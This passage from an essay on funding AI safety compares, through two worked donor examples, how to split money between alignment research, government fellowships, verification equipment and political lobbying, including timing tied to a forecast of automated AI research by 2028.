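In the middle row, more than half of the field's money should go to research, but the new donor should give nearly three quarters of their own money to steering because other funders have already funded most of the research.

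Skilled groups take years to build, which is another reason to keep both kinds of work going. If funders abandoned politics because Congress seemed unwilling to act, they would have few experienced advocates when an accident changed that. And without continued research, officials who finally wanted a safety standard might not know what it should require.

### Two donors

Suppose a private foundation has $10 million to give this year and one grant officer. The foundation can legally fund alignment research, fellowships for government advisers, and equipment for verifying an international slowdown. The officer guesses the gain from each in thousandths of a percentage point, choosing a figure for research that roughly matches the estimate of 0.15 points per $1 billion.

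| | Alignment research | Fellowships | Verification equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grant raises | t | q | d |
| Gain from $10 million | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Chance that nobody else would have funded it | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Share left after possible harm | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Rise in S if u is 40% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Rise in S if u is 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Whether research or fellowships rank higher depends on u, but the equipment ranks first either way. It stays first as long as its gain is above about 15, so the officer should spend most of the available time checking that guess. Hardware engineers could say whether the money would produce a working device, and former arms control officials could say whether either government would allow it into a data centre. If their answers lowered the estimated gain to 10, the officer would have to form a view about u.

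The second donor is an engineer at Anthropic and an American citizen, with $100,000 in cash and $1 million of shares that the company will match three to one if they go to charity. Giving the shares to a lobbying group would forfeit the match and the tax deduction, so a dollar for lobbying would have to do about six times as much good as a dollar for research. Even if u is zero, a point of q is worth only 3.6 points of t, so the lobbying dollar would still have to buy about 1.6 times as many points. The engineer could still fund steering and keep the match by using the shares to pay for fellowships, public campaigning by a charity, or legal help for whistleblowers, and someone with no stake in Anthropic could choose among them.

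The cash has no match, so it is better suited to politics. The engineer could give ten candidates $7,000 each, covering both the primary and the general election, and have $30,000 left for a lobbying group. The timing of AI progress might change that split. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the members of Congress elected that November won't take their seats until January 2029. An engineer who shares his forecast should put most of the $100,000 into lobbying the legislators already in office. One who expects full automation to take another decade can back new candidates, starting with the 2028 primaries. Federal campaign reports will list Anthropic as the donor's employer, so the engineer should first ask each campaign whether it wants the money.
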